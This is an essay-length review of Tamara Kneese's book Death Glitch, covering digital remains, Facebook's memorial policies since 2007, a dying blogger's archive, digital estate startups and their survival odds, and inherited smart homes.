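# Tamara Kneese's Death Glitch and its critique of techno-solutionism

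## What the book argues, and the concepts and methods behind it

In *Death Glitch: How Techno-Solutionism Fails Us in This Life and Beyond*, which Yale University Press published in August 2023, media scholar Tamara Kneese studies what happens to people's online lives when they die. A person who dies today is likely to leave email accounts, social media profiles, photographs in cloud storage and perhaps a house full of networked devices. Relatives may want these things for practical or sentimental reasons, but as Kneese told the Taipei Times (2023), there is no clear way to pass them on.

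Kneese argues that commercial platforms cannot sustain the long relationships that people have with their dead. Companies offer technical remedies such as a memorial setting for a profile, an online vault for passwords, or a chatbot that imitates a dead person using their data. She argues that each remedy depends on work that the product hides, usually done by a relative, a volunteer or a low-paid contractor.

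Kneese earned her doctorate in New York University's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication and then taught media studies at the University of San Francisco. She moved into industry, working first on the green software team at the chipmaker Intel and later at the Green Software Foundation. By the time the book came out, she had joined Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York, to run a lab on the harms algorithms cause. She is also an organizer with the Tech Workers Coalition, and she told the podcast host Hannabach (2023), in *Tamara Kneese on Death in the Digital Platform Age*, that her real passion is labor organizing. This shows in the book, where she keeps asking who does the work and who pays for it.

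The book has an introduction, four chapters of case studies and a conclusion. The first chapter covers memorial profiles on social media, beginning with those of the victims of the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech. The second covers the blogs of people with terminal illnesses, and the third covers startups that sell digital estate planning, in which people arrange who will receive or manage their accounts and files after they die. The fourth covers smart homes and two groups of futurists, the Long Now Foundation and the Mormon Transhumanist Association. The conclusion discusses the COVID-19 pandemic and the deaths of gig workers.

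### Where "techno-solutionism" comes from

The word "techno-solutionism" in the subtitle goes back to the Belarus-born writer Evgeny Morozov and his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. In an extract that Policy Options published, Morozov uses "solutionism" for the ideology behind recasting complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". He took the term from architecture and urban planning, where it was already an insult for favoring showy answers to messy questions. He told the anthropologist Schüll, in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, that he had been writing "silicon mentality" until he came across "solutionism" while reading about cities on a plane.

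Morozov argues that quick technical tools do not suit many hard problems, as critics of the "technological fix" had been saying since the 1960s. He also argues that much of what engineers set out to repair, such as inefficiency or ambiguity, was never a problem.

Kneese makes two criticisms of technological solutions to death. The practical one is that companies promised to keep people's data forever and then closed. The deeper one is that mortality is not a fault in need of repair. Kneese (2022) called finitude "an imperfection to be embraced" in *Breakdown as Method*, an article published the year before the book. She was following the communication theorist John Durham Peters, who holds that an attempt to reach the dead can be worth making even though it fails. A company that kept its promise for fifty years would be strong evidence against the practical criticism but not the deeper one,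 because even a flawless archive would leave the person dead and the mourner bereaved.

Kneese acknowledges, though, that some of the problems death causes are ordinary ones. At an event recorded in Data & Society's *Caring for Digital Remains*, she said that many relatives simply want to get into an account and remove or change it. Without the password, they have to work through each company's bureaucracy. Better software and clearer rules could make this much easier. The charge of solutionism applies more strongly to ambitious offers, such as perpetual storage or a simulated dead parent who answers questions.

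### The two senses of "glitch"

In everyday use, a glitch is a small technical fault. Wang (2025), in *Ephemeral Platforms, Enduring Memories*, traces the word to the Yiddish for a slippery place. Death is a glitch of this kind because most designers of online services pictured users who go on living. Facebook's founders, for example, built it for students at elite colleges and did not plan for users dying. When a user dies, the software carries on as before, and Wang gives the example of a cheerful reminder of a dead friend's birthday. An engineer would see this as a fault and look for a patch.

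Kneese also uses "glitch" in a more favorable sense. She writes that a death "reveals needs that designers did not originally consider" (quoted in shkspr.mobi's *Book Review*, 2025). The idea that a fault can teach something comes from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who argued in 1999 that people stop noticing infrastructure while it works and notice it again when the server goes down or the bridge washes out. Kneese applied this idea to the American politician Herman Cain, whose Twitter account kept posting after he died of COVID-19. The odd posts drew attention to the staff and relatives who were writing them.

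A breakdown draws attention to a system, however, but people still have to investigate to find the cause, as one of Kneese's own examples shows. During the pandemic, American state agencies blamed errors in their unemployment systems on COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s. The historian Mar Hicks showed that the old code was sound and the trouble lay in a newer website written in Java.

Kneese also draws on the writer Legacy Russell for the idea that a glitch can be something people do on purpose. Russell coined the phrase "glitch feminism" in 2013, and McCulloch, in *Activating the Glitch*, explains the glitch in it as a refusal to perform gender, race and embodiment as a dominant society defines them. In e-flux's *glitch throws shade*, glitching is a continuing action and a call to organize collectively. Kneese told the Cleveland Review of Books, in *Coding the Dead*, that this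 is why she describes gig workers as "glitching the system" when they use GoFundMe, a commercial fundraising site, to draw attention to deaths on the job and press for benefits. This use of the word goes beyond Star's theory, which explains how a failure makes hidden work visible. Whether anyone then changes the conditions of that work depends on organizing, money and law, and Kneese has to show it case by case.

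### The book's other terms

*Digital remains* are everything a dead person leaves on digital systems, such as a phone full of photographs, a half-finished blog, or an account that nobody can open.

*Communicative traces* are the same remains seen as traces of exchanges with other people, which gives them emotional value for the bereaved. A routine text message about buying milk may become something a widow cannot bear to delete a year after the sender's death. Kneese compares this change to what happens to a wooden spoon when the grandmother who cooked with it dies. She writes that technological solutions are "incommensurable with the sacred rituals attached to communicative traces" (quoted in Maddalena, 2024).

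*Platform temporality* is the short time horizon of technology companies, which release products quickly and update them constantly, in contrast to the long time that mourning takes. For example, Twitter upset many people when it announced that it would delete inactive accounts, because some of those accounts belonged to people who had died.

Two more terms are central to the book's politics, *care work* and *platform necropolitics*. Care work is the often unpaid and undervalued labor of looking after people and, for Kneese, their digital remains. A husband who nurses his wife and corrects the spelling in her last blog posts does both. Kneese uses platform necropolitics to mean the power of platforms over how people live, die and are remembered. She adapts the term from the political theorist Achille Mbembe, who used "necropolitics" for the power to decide who may live and who must die. Her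 term covers both an app that encourages a courier to take risks in traffic and a company's decision to erase a memorial, but these are very different harms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the concepts yield an argument of four steps.

1. Many people make a person's digital remains. A profile consists largely of other people's comments, tags and photographs, and it runs on software and servers that still other people look after.
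2. Digital remains need continual upkeep. Formats age, links break and subscriptions lapse.
3. The companies that hold the remains work for short-term return. Startups ship quickly to attract investors, and large platforms earn their money from the attention of the living.
4. The companies' promises of permanence therefore fail, and the upkeep falls on others.

Many people clearly contribute to a profile, and this already complicates inheritance. Kneese pointed out to Hannabach that estate law is mostly designed for one heir, usually a blood relative, who receives a fixed thing. A profile keeps changing as friends write on it. It is also unclear who could consent to its reuse, since its messages are part of conversations with people who may still be alive.

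Digital files also clearly need upkeep, as Kneese learned early. In her first job after college, she spent a year scanning archaeologists' notes from Honduras and Guatemala and moving old Lotus spreadsheets into Excel, and she found that somebody had to keep updating the files for them to stay the same. But the need for upkeep alone is not an argument against commercial companies in particular, because public archives and families who store files on hard drives face it too. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Interview with Tamara Kneese about Death Glitch*, she grants that drives and USB sticks decay, though she thinks they are more reliable than the web.

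Kneese's critique depends mainly on her claim about short-term return. Jacob Bruggeman, who interviewed her for the Cleveland Review of Books, suggested that platforms may handle users' deaths badly merely because of poor design, which they can correct, as Facebook partly has. Kneese answered in terms of profit. Mourning brings visits and comments, and people may stay on a declining platform because their dead are there, so a company has some reason to keep the profiles. But storage costs money, and hackers may get into accounts nobody watches. Kneese expects the cost to outweigh the benefit eventually. She told the Institute of Network Cultures that large stores of data made technology companies powerful, but that keeping them forever is expensive and a company can save money by preserving less. She would prefer adequately funded public archives to do this work.

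Most of the startups Kneese followed disappeared while she was still studying them, which supports her claim about startups. Her claim about the large platforms is a forecast. Facebook was twenty years old in 2024, and some of her interviewees had been visiting the profiles of their dead for fifteen years or more. "Cannot sustain" is too strong for a relationship that has lasted that long on a site that is still running. It would be safer to say that Facebook has made no binding commitment to keep running, and that mourners have no say if it stops.

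Wang argues that companies want one procedure for all their users, but mourning differs by religion, culture and family, so even a rich and durable company will serve many bereaved people badly. Facebook's survival weakens part of Kneese's case, and Wang's argument strengthens that part because it does not depend on any company closing.

### How Kneese did the research

Morozov ended his book by calling for close studies of everyday life, but when Schüll asked whether he would write one, he said somebody else would have to. Her sharper criticism was that Morozov had mocked people who track their own sleep and steps after reading their manifestos, without spending time among them. She had found them more thoughtful than he allowed. That criticism doesn't apply to Kneese, who began studying Facebook in 2006 and the afterlife startups in 2009, and talked at length with the people she criticizes.

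Kneese's method is ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods among the people she studies. She adapts it to a subject that has no single location and calls the result "network anthropology", a term she borrows from the ethnographer Jenna Burrell. She read archived Facebook profiles and interviewed startup founders, transhumanists and the relatives who look after the blogs of the dead. She also did fieldwork at the Internet Archive, the San Francisco nonprofit that stores copies of web pages, and at an anniversary festival of *Wired* magazine.

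Early in Kneese's research on companies that promised digital eternity, an anthropologist in her department wished her luck, because "that stuff won't last". He was right, and Kneese made the companies' failures part of her research, an approach she calls breakdown as method. As the companies vanished, she saved screenshots of their sites, their error messages and the emails announcing their closure. Her ethnography of new businesses became, in her words, "a history of failed attempts at digital posterity". The screenshots served as fieldnotes, and for some companies little else survives apart from scattered captures in the Internet Archive.

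Kneese acknowledges the weaknesses of this material. A screenshot records what one observer thought worth saving, without the links and data around it. It also degrades with repeated copying. The artist Pete Ashton posted a photograph to Instagram, took a screenshot of it, posted the screenshot, and repeated the process until, after ninety rounds, only noise remained. For ethical reasons, Kneese also came to avoid quoting people's intimate moments of grief, even when they were public, and to write about the underlying systems instead. This protects the mourners but makes her account of their feelings harder for readers to check.

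Case studies like these can show how a process works, such as how a dying man's password reaches his wife or what happens to the files a company held when it closes. A survey would miss most of this detail, but case studies cannot show how common such events are. A researcher who starts from breakdowns is unlikely to hear from families who closed an account in an afternoon. The vanished startups also need a comparison, because young companies often fail whatever they sell. Their closures show that a startup is an unreliable place to leave an heirloom, but not that startups dealing with death are especially likely to fail.

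The book's setting is mostly American, though Kneese also looked at estate-planning firms in Hong Kong, which decorated their sites with cute grim reapers, and in Britain, which copied the dull look of life insurers. In a later essay, the University of Helsinki's *Mining the dead*, she writes that platforms based in the United States intervene in mourning rituals around the world. This is a fair description of the reach of the companies' rules, since a policy made in California applies to accounts in Lagos or Seoul. Fieldwork in those places would be needed to learn how families there respond and whether the upkeep falls on the same relatives.

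## Facebook memorials and illness blogs, from 2007

People mourned one another online well before Facebook existed. Kneese told the Cleveland Review of Books that they did so on early mailing lists such as Future Culture and on The WELL, a discussion network that started in California in 1985. Volunteers moderated The WELL's forums, and Kneese told Hannabach how attached they were to keeping it going. On Facebook, by contrast, a company decided what happened to a dead member's page. The site had nearly nine million student users by early 2006.

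### Facebook's rule before the shooting

Kneese's first case is the shooting at Virginia Tech on April 16, 2007, in which a gunman killed 32 people. Accounts conflict about Facebook's policy on dead users' profiles at the time. Kneese told the Cleveland Review of Books that the company deactivated a profile if relatives supplied an obituary and a death certificate, and otherwise left it alone.

Student newspapers of the period reported a blunter rule. Tankard (2005), in *facebook farewells*, quoted Facebook spokesman Chris Hughes as saying that the company removed a dead student's profile whenever it learned of the death. Hughes said Facebook couldn't know whether the person would have wanted the profile to stay up, and couldn't control what other people wrote there. He gave much the same answer to Rourke (2006), in *Death in a digital age*, and added that Facebook usually learned of deaths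 from students, families or the media. Relatives could have screenshots of the profile but no access to it. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Facebook profiles become makeshift memorials* (2007), a spokeswoman said in February 2007 that friends could keep posting for 30 days before Facebook took the profile down. None of these statements mentions a death certificate.

In practice, the rule depended on someone telling Facebook about the death. The profile of Lydon Wells, a student at the University of Kansas, vanished about a week after he died in May 2005. Luis Pagan, a student at Brown, died while swimming off Mexico in January 2006, and his friends were still writing on his page thirteen months later. So Kneese is right that many profiles stayed up. The more likely reason is that nobody had told Facebook about the deaths, though it may have asked some families for documents.

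The older reports also suggest that Facebook had given some thought to death. By 2005 it had a rule that dead users' profiles were deleted, and a rationale for it. Some users had already objected. Friends of Wells started a Facebook group called "Bring Lyndy Back!", which 41 people joined, and one of them had copied his profile to a separate web page before it disappeared. Two months before the shooting, a friend of Pagan's proposed a "Memorial" status that users would consent to in advance. Other mourners preferred deletion. Lisa Stoller had been using her friend Sarah Channick's page to count down the days to a visit when a bus struck and killed Channick. Stoller told Rourke it was good that the page had come down, because seeing it would be too painful.

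### How Virginia Tech changed the rule

On the day of the Virginia Tech shooting, students used Facebook to find out who was alive. The Falls Church News-Press (2007) described a group called "I'm ok at VT", whose members urged one another to keep the phone lines free by marking themselves safe on their profiles. Hundreds of memorial groups followed within days, and journalists searched the victims' profiles for information.

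Facebook said it would apply its usual rule, under which the victims' pages would have been removed in mid-May. Kent Stater's *Mourning online helps some move on* also reported the rule that week. Friends and relatives petitioned the company to keep the pages, and according to The Temple News it revised the policy in mid-May. On May 21, Boing Boing's *Facebook profiles, dead or alive. No, seriously. Dead?* (2007) cited a USA Today report that the profiles would stay up in their last state.

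Facebook called the new arrangement a "Memorial State". It hid some parts of the profile for privacy, and the company encouraged people to mourn in groups. But the page of one victim, Maxine Turner, disappeared that summer and came back only in late August. Tina Diranian, her friend since kindergarten, said "it was like they were taking her away from me".

The 2007 petitioners asked for and got what Wells's friends had requested two years earlier. Their petition followed 32 deaths and had the attention of the national press. The episode is good evidence for Kneese's claim that users can change a platform's rules, but it also suggests how much attention they may need before a company responds.

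### Memorialized profiles since 2009

In October 2009, Facebook announced a general procedure that let friends or family ask it to memorialize a profile, as MPR News reported in *Facebook to 'memorialize' dead users' profiles* (2009). Facebook then removed the contact details, barred anyone from logging in, stopped suggesting the dead person to other users, and let only confirmed friends find the profile in a search. In February 2014, it dropped the restriction to friends and family and began to keep the user's chosen privacy settings, according to Fields (2014) in *Facebook Changes Access to Profiles of Deceased*. A year later it introduced the legacy contact, someone the user names in advance to look after the profile. Facebook released more tools in 2019. In *Facebook Launches New Tools For Profiles of Deceased Users*, Morris (2019) noted that automatic prompts from an open account could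 still hurt people.

Under Meta's current policy, *Memorialization*, the word "Remembering" appears above the dead person's name. Facebook friends, Instagram followers and relatives with the right documents can ask for this. The page's change log includes an early version in which the company promised not to remove, update or change anything on the profile, out of respect for the choices the person had made while alive. Later versions made exceptions for the bereaved. The family of someone who died by murder or suicide can now ask Meta to take down certain content about the death, and a murder victim's family can have the killer removed from the victim's listed friends.

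These changes partly meet both of Hughes's objections from 2005. A user can choose someone to look after the profile, and that person can ask for abusive comments to be removed. But the legacy contact exists on Facebook and not on Instagram. Kneese told the Taipei Times that the feature had not been popular, because people dislike thinking about their deaths and may change their minds about whom they want. She also complained that Facebook offers a one-size-fits-all solution with no room for different cultures, and Meta confirms that its policies are the same worldwide. The procedure relies on contract moderators, whose role became visible when requests piled up during the pandemic.

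Kneese still gives Facebook some credit. When she spoke to the Taipei Times in 2023, Twitter and TikTok had no way to mark a user as dead, and LinkedIn had one that few people knew about.

### What a dead user is worth to a platform

Kneese argues that dead users stay "productive" because the posts they wrote and the photographs they uploaded without pay still draw visitors to a site that sells advertising. She starts from Karl Marx's description of capital as dead labor and asks, "what is undead information?" (quoted in Maddalena, 2024, *Tamara Kneese, Death Glitch*). She answers that a company can extract further value from work whose author has died.

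The Temple News described a mother, Dawn Burke, who fits this account well. She had thought of Facebook as a place where her children posted funny pictures. After her daughter Dana died of a brain tumor in March 2007, Burke began using Dana's laptop, followed the email notifications to Dana's page, and found dozens of messages from friends. She became a regular visitor, returning a couple of times a week, and in September she wrote a message of her own.

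Visits like these probably become less frequent over time. Comments on a dead person's profile tend to surge just after the death, drop quickly and return for a day or so on anniversaries. Kneese told the Taipei Times that the commercial value of a digital graveyard "peters out at a point", while the costs of keeping it continue. Her claim is therefore strongest for the first months or years after a death. Whether platforms make or lose money on the dead over several decades depends on figures that only the platforms have, such as how many advertisements mourners see and what it costs to store an old profile.

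The number of dead users will grow. In *Are the dead taking over Facebook?*, Öhman and Watson (2019) combined United Nations mortality figures with the data Facebook provides to advertisers on its users' ages and countries to work out two scenarios.

| | No new users after 2018 | Growth of 13 percent a year until everyone has joined |
|---|---|---|
| Users who die before 2100 | 1.4 billion | 4.9 billion |
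| When the dead outnumber the living | About 2070 | Early in the 22nd century |

As the London Review of Books' *Ghosts in the network* pointed out, the lower figure is 98 percent of the 1.43 billion users in the data. Nearly everyone who was on Facebook in 2018 would therefore have died by the end of the century. ScienceAlert reported that in this scenario deaths peak in 2077, at more than 29 million. According to Live Science's *Facebook Will Be Littered with More 'Zombie' Profiles Than Living Ones*, Öhman and Watson called both scenarios implausible and expected the real number to fall between them. In both, most of the dead are in non-Western countries, where Kneese did little of her fieldwork.

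The projection counts people who will die, but newspapers often reported it as a count of profiles that will exist. That assumes Facebook will still be running in 2070 and will have kept them all, which Kneese doubts. Öhman and Watson share her worry about letting a company decide whether to keep the profiles. They argue that a purely commercial approach to preserving this data carries ethical and political risks, and they want other interested parties to have a say.

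### Derek Miller's blog

Kneese's second case is people who blogged while they were dying. Unlike the students at Virginia Tech, they knew their writing would outlast them and could prepare for it. Derek K. Miller, a writer and editor near Vancouver, prepared more carefully than most. He had run a personal website since 1997 and a blog on it since 2000. He learned in 2007 that he had advanced colorectal cancer, and he died on May 3, 2011, aged 41.

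Miller wrote his posts with Blogger, a free service that Google had bought in 2003. Blogger used FTP, an old file transfer method, to send the finished pages to a server he rented. In early 2010 Google announced that it would end this feature, which fewer than one in 200 Blogger users still needed. Miller had to find another system, and he explained his choice in a series of posts that includes *Ready to move* (Miller, 2010).

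Miller wanted his blog to consist of static files, which are finished text files that the server simply sends out. On most blogs, software assembles each page from a database whenever a reader asks for it. The database can become corrupted, and hackers may eventually break into the site if nobody keeps the software updated. Miller wanted someone to be able to copy his whole site to a new server after his death and have it work at once. He wrote that he did not want to "plan for future database administration in my will". He tested WordPress with a plugin against a rival program, Movable Type, and moved to Movable Type that May.

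When Miller made the move, he left almost ten years of old posts as they were and closed them to new comments. This made the archive sturdier, but it also ended conversations that, by Kneese's account, are much of what gives digital remains their value.

Miller also wrote a farewell, *The last post* (Miller, 2011), for his family and friends to publish. He called it the first part of turning an active website into an archive. So many people came to read it that the server failed. The site recovered and was still online in April 2026, almost fifteen years after his death. Somebody has added a notice of his death to the top of the page *About This Website and Me* (Miller). Below the notice, in the old text, he still lives in Burnaby and invites readers to email him.

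### Upkeep as care work

Maddalena reports that Miller's widow, Airdrie, maintains what he left, which is spread across his site and aging services such as Flickr. In her interviews with Hannabach and the Taipei Times, Kneese described what the spouses and other relatives of such bloggers may have to do:

- correct and upload posts when the writer is too ill to do it alone
- publish the farewell message, in some cases shortly before the writer has died
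- pay for the web hosting and the domain name
- answer email from readers, including new ones who discover the blog after the death
- convert files to newer formats, and move them when a hard drive wears out or a storage company goes bankrupt

With static files, Airdrie Miller didn't have to maintain a database, but somebody still had to pay the host. Derek Miller had recognized that the site would need some upkeep, and his plan for moving it required a person with his passwords, one of his computers and a little knowledge of the web. Using static files reduced the work but did not eliminate it, which was more useful than what the startups offered, though less than they promised.

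Kneese calls these tasks care work because they often fall to the person who is already nursing the writer and running the household. She borrows the phrase "digital housekeeping" from the media theorist Kylie Jarrett. Blog readers don't see the wife's proofreading, just as guests in a clean house don't see the cleaning. The comparison to care work is most convincing in the last months of an illness, when the same person may be managing both the medicines and the blog. Ten years later, the work may amount to a yearly bill and a few emails, which are harder to compare to nursing.

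She also argues that women often do this work. That would fit how families divide other care, but a set of chosen cases cannot show how large women's share is. Men also do this work, as Gizmodo's *What should we do with the online undead* recounts. After the blogger Mac Tonnies died, his friend Mark bought hosting space and backed up his websites. Mark had to work with Tonnies's parents, who were trying to trace where their son's credit card payments were going.

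Kneese points to an essay by the media scholar Shannon Mattern, who cautions against romanticizing repair and asks who finds maintenance an adventure and who finds it drudgery. The Millers' case shows the difference. Derek Miller, comparing publishing systems in 2010, wrote that for the geek in him the change was "sort of fun". A survivor who inherits the passwords may not share that interest, but may also feel that letting the site lapse would be a second loss. Kneese doesn't think families always owe the dead this effort. She told the Taipei Times that people should not expect everything they accumulate online to pass to the next generation.

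### How fragile the platforms have been

Some of Kneese's interviewees have visited dead users' profiles for fifteen years or more, which weakens her claim that platforms are fragile. But they could do so only because Facebook kept the profiles, and in the spring of 2007 the company was about to decide against keeping them.

Events in 2023 support her more clearly. Google and Twitter, which became X that year, both moved to remove long-inactive accounts. Such rules typically depend on whether the owner has logged in, so an account can count as abandoned even if a hundred friends read it every year. Kneese told the Cleveland Review of Books that many companies forget about the dead when they clear out old profiles or free up unused usernames. The removals are weaker evidence for her view that the dead cost more than they earn. She told the Taipei Times that cost was part of the reason, but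 closing dormant accounts also protects a company against hackers.

Mourners have had little chance of guessing which company to trust. In 2006, MySpace, then Facebook's larger rival, would have seemed the safer choice. Rourke described the MySpace page of Olamide Adeyooye, a student found dead in October 2005, where her boyfriend left a message the following Valentine's Day. Her friend Ashley Petrey thought the page should never come down. MySpace had left it alone, while Facebook was deleting such pages at the time. In *Death, Disrupted*, Kneese (2019) listed MySpace among the obsolete social networks, along with Friendster and GeoCities. By then, Facebook had become the place with memorials.

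Sites hosted outside the platforms are also at risk. After the deaths of two well-known web writers, *Posthumous Hosting and Digital Culture* (2010) warned that when a person dies, nobody pays the hosting company and the work disappears. A memorialized Facebook profile depends on Facebook, but it costs the family nothing and can survive years of neglect. Miller's site, which is independent of Facebook, could disappear after a few missed payments.

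A large service may also stay in business but drop a feature that a person's archive relies on. In February 2010 Miller warned his readers that Gmail, Facebook, Flickr, Twitter and WordPress.com could all go away, and that anyone who built on free tools needed a plan B. All five were still running fifteen years later, Twitter under its new name, but within about three months of his warning Blogger had dropped the feature that had published his own site for almost a decade.

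## Digital estate startups, smart homes and the pandemic

By 2009 Facebook's policy was to keep dead users' profiles, but some relatives, unlike the Virginia Tech petitioners, wanted them taken down. Stephanie Bemister asked the company to remove the profile of her late brother William, a journalist. It refused until the Consumerist, a consumer-rights blog, posted her letter. MIT Technology Review's *Your Web 2.0 Beneficiary* (2009) described her case on March 10, the day the startup Legacy Locker opened.

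### What the companies sold

Legacy Locker stored customers' usernames and passwords and released them to a chosen beneficiary after the customer died. According to CRN's *Legacy Locker*, customers could name as many beneficiaries as they liked and write "Legacy Letters" for the site to email once someone had reported the death. The company also courted professional estate planners.

Deathswitch specialized in posthumous letters. It checked on its customers by email and, if they stopped answering, sent out the messages they had prepared. Kneese told the Taipei Times that many early firms had a playful side, and that customers could use them to reveal a secret or get the last word in an argument. Dead Social offered a "social media will" with goodbye videos and a final status update, along with instructions for the funeral and organ donation.

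A second wave of companies came with the pandemic. Rikard Steiber, a former marketing director at Google, founded GoodTrust, where users list their accounts and what should happen to each. He told Fortune (2021) that his company knew "exactly the information and documentation these companies require". A family that hires GoodTrust after a death needs the company to last only until the paperwork is done, whereas a 40-year-old who gave Legacy Locker a list of passwords might have needed that company to last for decades.

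### Life insurance and the duty to plan

Kneese compares digital estate planning with life insurance. In the early 19th century, many Americans thought it sinful to put a price on a life. In a 1979 history of the industry, the sociologist Viviana Zelizer described how insurers overcame this objection by presenting a policy as part of a good death and as a responsible husband's duty to his wife and children. Kneese thinks digital estate planning is acquiring the same moral tone, with considerate people now expected to leave their digital accounts in order. She sees digital assets as something of a "democratizing force", because people with no house or savings still leave photographs and messages, so this duty could reach more people than life insurance did.

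The startups also lacked the financial safeguards of life insurance. Life insurers collect premiums for decades, American states make them hold reserves, and state guaranty associations cover many policies if an insurer fails. Digital estate companies often gave their service away, which Kneese thinks is one reason they folded so quickly. These companies urged people to treat planning as a duty but made so little provision for their own future that it is hard to blame people for neglecting it.

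### What American law allows

Kneese told the Taipei Times that an online account is a contract with one person and ends when that person dies. Leaving someone the password usually breaks the company's terms, so Legacy Locker's main product relied on passing on passwords in a way that many companies did not permit. The password may also be out of date, and using it on a financial account can set off fraud checks.

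State law has since given executors a clearer route. In 2015 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes, published the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, and nearly every state has adopted some version of it. The act puts a person's instructions in order of priority:

1. a choice made in the company's own tool, such as Facebook's legacy contact
2. a will, trust or power of attorney
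3. the company's terms of service, if the person left no instructions

An executor generally cannot read a dead person's emails unless that person consented before dying, but can obtain a record of who wrote to whom and when. A will that gives this consent can therefore provide much of what Legacy Locker sold, without relying on a startup.

People still have to write the will or find the settings. Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech Is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* argues that if they don't, the platforms decide what survives. Kiplinger's *What Happens to Your Digital Assets When You Die?* warns that heirs may wait for money held in PayPal or never get it, and that cryptocurrency can be lost for good if the executor has no key. Sending the right documents doesn't always help either. Kneese describes a British widower who sent PayPal his wife's death certificate and will, as the company had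 asked. PayPal then wrote to his wife to say she was in breach of contract.

### The case for several heirs

Kneese told Hannabach that inheritance is a "very conservative" idea. Because many people help make a person's digital remains, she wants a network of people to keep them, rather than a single heir. She draws on queer ideas of kinship, in which family may include friends and partners with no legal tie. She also mentioned the colleagues of a remote worker who died. They had never met their coworker in person and did not know how to reach the family. An estate plan built around next of kin would have left out these colleagues, and the family might not have known about them.

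Doyle and Brubaker (2024), who study how people plan for their data after death, offer some independent support. They found that starting with an inventory of assets, as planners do with houses and jewelry, may not work well for data. People did better when a facilitator helped them start with their relationships and values. This evidence is about how to make a plan and does not show whether several keepers look after an archive better than one.

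Sharing the upkeep of a dead person's accounts has its own difficulties. Friends and parents may disagree about whether a profile should stay up, as Facebook users did in 2006, and someone needs the authority to settle it. A bill may also go unpaid because each person thinks another has paid it. Google's tool for inactive accounts lets a user name up to ten people to receive data. This works for photographs, because everyone can have a copy, but a profile where friends are still writing is harder to divide.

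### Will the company outlive the customer?

By 2019 nearly all the digital estate companies Kneese had researched were gone. She named ten, including Legacy Locker, Deathswitch, Entrustet and MyWebWill, and most of the founders she had interviewed had left the business. She told the Cleveland Review of Books that most of the companies closed long before they could pass data from one generation to the next. The closures are well documented, but it is harder to establish that data was not passed on. Legacy Locker ran for almost five years, and some of its customers must have died in that time. Only the company's records could show how many beneficiaries received those customers' passwords.

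Kneese blames the way Silicon Valley finances companies. Investors expect most startups to fail, and founders can take pride in a failure. She cites Dutch economists who found that entrepreneurs tend to overestimate how long both they and their companies will survive. Her argument depends only on a digital estate company being likely to close before its customer dies, even if such companies fail no more often than other startups.

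If a company has a 10 percent chance of closing each year, its chance of lasting ten years is about 35 percent (0.9^10). Its chance of lasting forty years, which a customer who signs up at 40 might well need, is about 1.5 percent.

Judging by official figures, the assumed rate seems about right for the first decade and too pessimistic after that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 34.7 percent of American business establishments that opened in 2013 were still operating ten years later. Of the establishments that opened in March 1994, 26 percent survived 15 years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2010), and a later count found 18 percent still open in 2017 (*18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*).

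| Years after opening | Still open if 10 percent close each year | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 percent | 34.7 percent |
| 15 | 21 percent | 26 percent |
| 23 | 9 percent | 18 percent |
| 40 | 1.5 percent | none available |

The gap widens because businesses are most likely to close in their first year, and those that survive the early years close less often. Between 2009 and 2017, only about 4 percent of the remaining establishments from 1994 closed each year. If that rate held, about 9 percent of the original group would reach their fortieth year. That is six times the illustration's figure, but still a poor chance for anyone choosing where to leave an heirloom.

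These statistics cover restaurants and shops as well as software companies. In the information sector, the closest match, ten-year survival was lower, at 29.1 percent. The statistics also count places of business, and a business can survive while its product disappears. The Next Web's *Digital death startup Legacy Locker acquired by password management service PasswordBox* (2013) reported that PasswordBox would keep Legacy Locker's site online for 60 more days. Customers could move to PasswordBox with a free lifetime subscription if they opened an account by January 20, 2014. After that, Legacy Locker would destroy the data on its servers. PasswordBox kept the Legacy Locker name for one of its features until Intel Security bought PasswordBox, according to The Digital Beyond's *Intel Enters Digital Legacy Arena with Acquisition of PasswordBox*. A business reporter might count both sales as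 successes, but a customer who had died in 2012 could have lost everything in their account if their family hadn't yet heard about it.

For living customers the closure was mainly a nuisance, because they could copy out their passwords and go elsewhere. The odds are also much better for someone who is already dying, since under the 10 percent assumption a company has an 81 percent chance of lasting two years. Kneese's argument is strongest for young customers and for services that promise to keep storing things after a customer dies. Chatbot companies also make such promises, and HereAfter AI has since closed and StoryFile has gone through bankruptcy.

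Several arrangements would weaken the argument by making a company's survival matter less:

- **Exportable data.** Most platforms let users download an archive, though Kneese told the Taipei Times that the process is far from straightforward. The copies also need upkeep of their own, as she notes in Bunk's *Dead Links*.
- **Trusts.** A trust can pay for hosting and replace a trustee who dies. But somebody has to put money into it, and few families would do so for a blog.
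- **Public archives.** These can outlast any one company or heir. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine doesn't capture private profiles, however, and Kneese told the Institute of Network Cultures that copyright lawsuits make the nonprofit vulnerable.

Kneese doesn't think companies should be responsible for people's whole digital afterlives. She told the Taipei Times that the most robust way forward may be regulation requiring companies to have a comprehensive way to handle digital remains. A rule requiring a closing company to deliver its files to named heirs, much as guaranty associations protect policyholders, would address the worst outcome of the Legacy Locker sale.

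### Smart homes that heirs cannot run

A smart home is a stranger inheritance than a list of passwords because the heirs may have to live in it. Kneese interviewed people looking after smart homes whose owners had died or moved away. She told the Taipei Times about lights that drifted off schedule, an alarm system with an uncanny bug, and blinds that nobody knew how to reprogram. In Death Glitch, she describes a house in Provo, Utah, that its owner rented out through Airbnb. When the smart blinds stopped working, the guests didn't know how to operate them, and the blinds stayed shut.

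The librarian Jessamyn West had a similar experience in her late father's house, as *Posthumous hackathon* recounts. He had programmed the office lights to go off at 10 p.m. to remind himself to go to bed. West did not know his "ruleset," and the room would go dark while she was working or reading.

In the book, Kneese calls smart homes "fundamentally incompatible with the collective care work needed to keep them running" (quoted by shkspr.mobi). These cases support a milder claim, since West's father could have left a page of instructions and an ordinary wall switch would have helped the guests in Provo. Kneese makes a better point when she tells the Institute of Network Cultures that designers tailor the ideal smart home to one person and ignore the rest of the household. On that account, the trouble starts while the owner is alive, and the owner's death removes the one person who could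 fix it.

### The Long Now Foundation and the Mormon transhumanists

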